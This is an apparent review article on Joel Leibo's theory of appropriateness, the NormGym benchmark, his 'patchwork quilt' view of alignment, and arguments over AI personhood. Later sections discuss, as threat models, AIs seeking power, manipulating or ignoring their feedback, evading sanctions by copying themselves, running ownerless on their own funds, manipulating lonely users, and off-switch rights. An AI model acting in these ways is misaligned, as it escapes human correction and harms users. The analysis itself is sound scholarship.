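Leibo follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan in defining a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. A behaviour is a norm if a widely shared convention of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. Taking off one's hat at dinner is a norm if people in general frown at hats because that is what people do, but not if one man privately dislikes them. Norms apply between strangers, whereas friends who take turns paying for dinner are following a standard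 of appropriateness that depends on their history together.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) defines a sanction as information from other people that reverses which of two actions is more likely. Suppose a man in a cinema will talk aloud with probability 0.6 and whisper with probability 0.4. If someone hisses at him and the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9, the hiss is a sanction. It can have the same effect on a stranger who only heard it.

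A listener at MIT struggled with the difference between "what should I do" and "what should a person like me do". Leibo replied that in reinforcement learning a reward or punishment changes the individual who receives it, whereas a sanction changes people's idea of what anyone in a role should do. People complain about a president's conduct without intending to be president themselves. Their friends learn what to expect of presidents, and whoever takes office next already knows the standard without learning it by trial and error.

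Explicit norms are those people can state in words, such as laws and proverbs. They are stored in memory and affect behaviour when something brings them to mind. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, are hard to put into words. In the model, repetition stores them in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. According to the theory, this is why appropriate behaviour is mostly automatic.

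Precedent also explains why norms are hard to change. One person who breaks with a norm adds a single example against thousands. If many people change together, each adds to the new precedent and starts sanctioning the old behaviour, so the change speeds up. In an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, a minority of about 25% was enough to get a whole group to adopt its convention. Governments can also start a change. A study comparing US states that legalised gay marriage at different times found that legalisation itself shifted attitudes. A legislature can change an explicit norm by passing a law, but implicit norms change only as people's experience does. All of this fits the theory, but models in which people respond to rewards and penalties also produce tipping points.

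### Rationality as a norm

The 2024 paper already included standards of justification among the things that norms govern, and Leibo and colleagues built the 2026 paper around this idea. They argue that listing options and choosing the one with the highest expected value is a practice that people learn and that some communities enforce. For example, an economist's paper will be rejected if it violates the axioms of expected utility. In other settings, the same procedure may be inappropriate.

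Leibo and colleagues' best example is a study of Hadza bow makers, who live by hunting in Tanzania. Their bows work well enough to provide most of the meat in the Hadza diet. Yet the expert makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and they justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". Leibo and colleagues think the makers are doing what a master bow maker does, although an economist could describe them as if they were solving an optimisation problem.

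The theory also treats both fast intuition and slow, careful thought as pattern completion, with careful thought just a longer chain, rather than a separate system that corrects intuition. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, the quick answer for the ball is 10 cents. A longer chain sets up two equations and gets 5 cents. But longer chains can also lead to mistakes. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave people a table of data about gun control that was easy to misread. When the correct reading went against their politics, people who were good with numbers could do worse, because they were better at explaining the result away. This finding fits better with the view that reasoning is a habit that a person's loyalties can influence than with the view that it exists to correct bias.

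### Testing the theory

The theory predicts that distraction will interfere with explicit norms, which need a long chain of thought, but not with implicit ones. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people doing a second mental task stopped rationalising their moral judgments but kept the judgments. This result is consistent with the theory, but theories with two separate systems also predict it, and the experiment dates from 2007, before the theory was proposed. A more distinctive prediction is that repetition changes implicit norms but argument doesn't. If a single good argument permanently changed people's automatic judgments, even when they were distracted, that would count against the theory.

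Leibo thinks that his theory and theories based on reward can both account for all the existing data, but that his is simpler. The argument for equal explanatory power is that a powerful enough network will choose the action that maximises r if its prompt includes the sentence "the goal is to maximise r". But a network that can complete any pattern can match almost any behaviour, which makes the theory hard to refute. The theory also gets rid of the reward function by assuming a network that has already absorbed a culture and its norms, which is a large assumption to leave out when judging simplicity. Leibo and his colleagues accept that they have less to say about where culture came from.

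The theory has smaller gaps. Leibo and colleagues point out that the link between norms and sanctions, one of the five facts, follows directly from how the theory defines a norm. They also concede in the 2024 paper that the theory does not immediately suggest a role for dopamine, whose function reward-based theories explain well.

Leibo and colleagues also conjectured that populations with established norms will tend to keep them, and that newcomers will adopt them by observing sanctions. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Johns Hopkins University, has since tested language models on something very close to the conjecture about newcomers. A newcomer enters a grid world, such as a café or a clothing store, where everyone is subject to a hidden norm. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, such as queuing in a zigzag. A red X appears on anyone who breaks the norm.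 The newcomer has 200 steps to work it out and must then complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding 55.3% of the time in a layout it had already seen, compared with 44.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.7% when told the norm, so the tasks themselves were not the problem. The human score was 88%, but this counts only the best performance on each norm, so a typical person may do worse.

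The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from seeing others break the norm, and hardly at all from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It revised this supposed rule only after being penalised itself, although other agents had already broken it 173 times without penalty. Leibo says reinforcement learners behave this way, and the result is a problem for a theory that uses language models to stand in for people. It is less of a problem for his claim about people, because most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes. The set-up may also have made it harder for the models to learn by watching. Their prompts kept a permanent record of violations but only the last ten steps of everything else, so most of the compliance they saw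 soon dropped out of the prompt.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some of the norms and tested it on others. The best training raised its success from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour. The experiment used reinforcement learning and did not try training the model to predict what happens next, which is how Leibo and colleagues suggest people's networks learn.

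## Published views on AI risk, alignment and personhood

Leibo told an MIT audience in March 2025 that his team studies the risks that arise when people change their behaviour in response to AI. He gave social media as an obvious example of a technology that worked this way. He also mentioned fishing, since a fishery where people use dynamite settles into a very different state from one where they use nets. He took this approach from research associated with Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems.

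Leibo uses the term "equilibrium selection risk" for the danger that a society will end up in a worse equilibrium than it could have reached. He illustrated it with a game in which players each get 3 for matching on C, 1 for matching on A and nothing for a mismatch.

A technology could move people from C to A by raising the reward for matching on A. Suppose many people play this game with random partners, and a share p of them choose C. Choosing C then earns 3p on average and choosing A earns 1 − p, so C is the better choice as long as p is above a quarter. A society where everyone chooses C will stay there unless more than three-quarters of its members switch. If a new technology raises the reward for matching on A from 1 to 2, people are still better off if everyone chooses C, but A becomes the better choice once more than 60% have switched. Leibo also sees an opportunity here, since a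 society stuck at A could move up to C.

He gave several examples from AI. One was that disinformation is now cheap to produce, and democracies may not cope with the strain. Another was cybersecurity, where the balance between attackers and defenders could shift if it becomes easy to find zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. He thought labour markets were also natural to describe in this way. He treated these as research questions and did not predict their outcomes.

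### Thick and thin morality

Leibo argues against basing alignment on shared values. He starts by defining a society, following the political theorist Chantal Mouffe and others, as a group that stays stable even though its members disagree. Courts, parliaments and ideas of appropriate behaviour hold it together. He said that people who work on AI risk tend to assume instead that a society ultimately has a shared goal, and he called this view dangerous.

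He also borrows the political philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between thick morality, the whole moral code of a particular culture, and thin morality, the part that all cultures share. Thick morality includes who deserves what, which hand to shake with, and whether to put on a hat or take one off in a temple. Someone who wears hot pink to a funeral may provoke moral anger, although the colour makes no material difference. According to Leibo, people find it hard to tell which of their own rules make no material difference and which have a deeper purpose.

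He said many researchers are looking for the thin part so they can build it into machines. He would prefer them to study how people with different thick moralities manage to live together. He called this a guiding principle and said he had no exact method for applying it.

### The patchwork quilt

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing...* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and four colleagues turned these ideas into an argument about alignment. The title draws on the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a quilt rather than to seeing a deep truth more clearly. Google DeepMind lists the essay among its blogs, talks and books, but the essay includes a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own.

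In the essay, Leibo and colleagues argue against what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational agents with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually agree on one correct set of beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace with a different one and still get a consistent geometry. They say a theory of AI safety can likewise work without assuming convergence.

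Leibo and colleagues' main example of a proposal that relies on the axiom is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described in 2004. An AI would aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. This would make today's disagreements look partly like mistakes. Leibo and colleagues answer that some disagreements persist however much people learn or talk. One culture may think it fair to divide things equally, while others divide them by need, effort or rank. They also worry that anyone who tries to establish a single answer will coerce those who reject it.

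This evidence can't refute the axiom, because nobody has ever observed people under ideal conditions. Leibo and colleagues claim only that the axiom is optional and doubtful. They would replace the question of how to align AI with human values with the question "How can we live together?", and they make four recommendations:

- AI systems should have much more information about their situation, such as the place, the people present and their roles.
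- Communities should be able to shape the behaviour of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval after their release.
- Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should each have some authority over how systems behave.

A comedy-writing assistant can risk an offensive joke that would be unacceptable from a technical support assistant. If a system can't tell whether it is in a library or a casino, its designers have to make it bland enough for the library. Leibo and colleagues would therefore like to see many specialised systems, which could share one underlying model whose provider would maintain the basic safety limits. They acknowledge that the first recommendation is a problem for privacy, and suggest safeguards such as processing personal data on the user's own device.

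Leibo and his co-authors think disagreement matters even for preventing human extinction. Someone has to decide which burdens are acceptable and who bears them, and everyone benefits from lower risk whether or not they contributed. This is the same kind of dilemma as cleaning the river in the game Clean Up.

### Objections and replies

None of the four recommendations would obviously stop an AI that pursues a harmful goal of its own. Leibo and colleagues expect some AIs to seek power, as some people do, and doubt that researchers can remove this drive from every AI. They think the main danger is that one agent or alliance will gain overwhelming power, and they want several centres of authority that can monitor and sanction one another.

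This could work while every AI still depends on others who can punish it. An AI that can manipulate or ignore its feedback is the hard case. Leibo and colleagues raise this case and propose decentralised feedback designed to grow stronger under attack, but they don't explain how to build it. If AIs do much of the monitoring, people will also need to know that those AIs are trustworthy, which is the original alignment problem.

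Some commenters on the essay's forum version thought it misdescribed its opponents. One said that values are free parameters, meaning that a rational agent can have any values, so there is no reason to expect agreement. On this reading, coherent extrapolated volition applies only where human values are already compatible. Leibo replied that values are not free parameters, because in his theory they come from conventions, norms and institutions. He added that anyone looking for what human values have in common does so from inside one culture, and that people in another culture may see the result as an imposition.

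Another commenter said that the hard part of alignment is getting an AI to have the goals its makers intended, not discovering an objective morality. Leibo answered that many people say they separate the two problems but may treat them as identical without noticing. That may be true of some people, but a developer who wants only that an AI not kill anyone still has to make sure it has that goal. Cultural disagreement about fairness has little to do with why this is hard.

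A third commenter, who expected superhuman AI before 2028, complained that the essay was about making chatbots polite. Leibo replied that rudeness is just a common way for today's systems to act inappropriately, and that the possible harm will grow as people give AI more authority to make decisions. He thought the worst outcomes under his theory were as bad as those under anyone else's. The commenter had also objected to the prediction, in the 2024 paper on appropriateness, that AI-only societies were unlikely on Earth. Leibo conceded that this prediction did not really follow from the theory.

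There was also a moral objection from a reader who could not reconcile the quilt with the belief that some practices are atrocities, even if a community considers them essential to its culture. Leibo and colleagues deny in the essay that every practice is acceptable. They say that peaceful coexistence often depends on widely held condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, but they regard these condemnations as principles that particular political systems defend, not as timeless truths. The condemnations still serve much the same purpose as a thin morality, so the two sides may disagree more about why the worst acts should be forbidden than about whether they should be.

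### Personhood as a bundle

Leibo takes a similar approach to AI personhood. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society gives to something because doing so is useful. They model this on Ostrom's work on property with Edella Schlager, which showed that someone can hold some of an owner's rights without holding them all. For example, a farmer may be allowed to graze animals on a field but not to sell it. Likewise, a court could hold an AI liable for damage even if the AI had no right to vote. The AI would also need to be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it face consequences.

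Leibo and colleagues' central example is an AI that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. If it keeps running after its owner dies and causes harm years later, the victim has nobody to sue. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem, because shipowners may be far away or hidden behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI's money or suspend its software.

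A bundle can also consist mainly of rights, rather than responsibilities like the ship's. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognising it as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to care for it. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that feels a similar duty to an AI trained on the diaries, messages and videos of the family's late matriarch.

Leibo and colleagues conclude that requiring every AI to have a responsible owner would not be enough. An owner may escape liability by arguing that the AI's actions were unforeseeable, and in the hardest cases the owner is dead or impossible to find. Where there is an owner, they suggest a version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave could use to do business and that capped the owner's liability. An AI could similarly be required to hold registered capital or insurance.

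A sanctioned AI might evade the penalty by copying itself and returning under a new name. Leibo and colleagues outline two remedies. One gives each AI a permanent registered identity, backed by money that it forfeits if it breaks the rules. The other allows an AI to operate only as part of a network of supervisors, colleagues and organisations, who share some of the consequences. A copy would then need someone willing to vouch for it.

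The economics may be harder than this suggests. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), points out that an owner can split one business among many AI entities, each with very little capital, so a capital requirement for each entity achieves little. Many entities may also run on the same model, so one defect can make them all cause harm at once. Zucca concludes that the model developer's incentives matter most, and under current rules developers pay for only a small part of the harm. Leibo and colleagues don't address these incentives because they assume that developers are already accountable.

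### Designs that exploit social instincts

Leibo and colleagues also describe cases where treating an AI as a person does harm. A companion AI can encourage its user to feel obligations towards it by remembering birthdays, keeping a steady personality and pretending to need rest. Lonely users may be especially easy to exploit. Other deceptions are brief, as when a caller uses a cloned voice to impersonate a relative who urgently needs money.

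People can become attached to machines even without such tricks. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan named and promoted their units' Packbot robots, and some risked their lives to protect them, though they knew the machines could not suffer. Developers can profit from encouraging attachment, while families and courts have to deal with the resulting disputes. Leibo and colleagues therefore propose that any protection for an AI's welfare should come with rules against manipulation.

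Leibo and his colleagues don't think consciousness should settle who counts as a person. If a man's will names an AI as executor, his family needs to know whether the AI is competent, faithful to his wishes and hard to manipulate, and none of this depends on whether it is conscious. The argument is convincing for responsibilities but weaker for rights. The researchers advise regulators to focus on reducing conflict between humans rather than on the supposed feelings of AIs. If an AI could suffer but nobody cared about it, this approach would give regulators no reason to help it.

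### Hoel and Aguirre's case against AI personhood

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, oppose any form of personhood for AI. They distinguish natural personhood, which humans have, from juristic personhood, which companies have, and argue that natural personhood requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good and bad. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious at all, and that even a conscious one would not have this kind of consciousness, partly because today's systems operate more like swarms than individuals.

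Hoel and Aguirre oppose juristic personhood for AI because, they argue, almost any right would lead to more rights until humans lost power. At least four US states prohibit AI personhood, but Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run entirely on its own. Hoel and Aguirre say this would in practice give the agent the rights of a corporation. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) expects a substantial push for legal personhood soon from individuals, companies and AIs themselves.

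Hoel and Aguirre's abstract does not mention Leibo's paper, but the two papers conflict directly. Leibo and colleagues largely reject the distinction between natural and legal persons, since they think communities confer both statuses. They also assume that a society can grant parts of the bundle and stop there. Corporations support this assumption, since they have long owned property and made contracts without being able to vote. But people run corporations, and Hoel and Aguirre want natural persons to control AI systems too.

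Leibo's theory gives some support to the fear of a slippery slope. In that theory, norms can change quickly once enough people change together, and the personhood paper describes users of companion AIs whose attachments could become political demands for rights. Leibo and colleagues anticipate this pressure but offer no way to keep a limited bundle from expanding.

The papers are closer on practical matters. Both support registering AI systems, and neither would let people use AI to avoid liability. Hoel and Aguirre would also require AI decisions to be readable by humans in court. The papers still differ on ownerless agents, because such an agent already violates a rule of human control. Leibo and colleagues want a procedure for dealing with one once it exists. That procedure might not require calling the agent a person, however, if a court could seize it as property.

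Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, address a related fear that rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous AI. They argue that US law could allow a mandatory off-switch even for an AI with the rights of a natural person, if switching it off suspended it reversibly and preserved its weights and current state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. If they are right, one of the worst consequences of granting rights could be avoided legally, though people would still need the power and the will to use the switch.

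### Talks and public accounts

Leibo put his name to the quilt and personhood papers, but they are joint work and may not express each point as he would. His talks and forum replies are better evidence of how he would put it himself. In its notice for his 2023 seminar in Berlin, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development wrote that he considers cooperation "the quintessential human ability" and wants to build its principles into societies of machines.

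Leibo has a personal website and posts on Bluesky as jzleibo, where he describes himself as "a multi-agent artificial general intelligence". He used the account to summarise the personhood paper in a nine-part thread and to invite people to try Concordia, which is open source and works with any language model. Much of the rest is reposts of other people's remarks, which he may not agree with.
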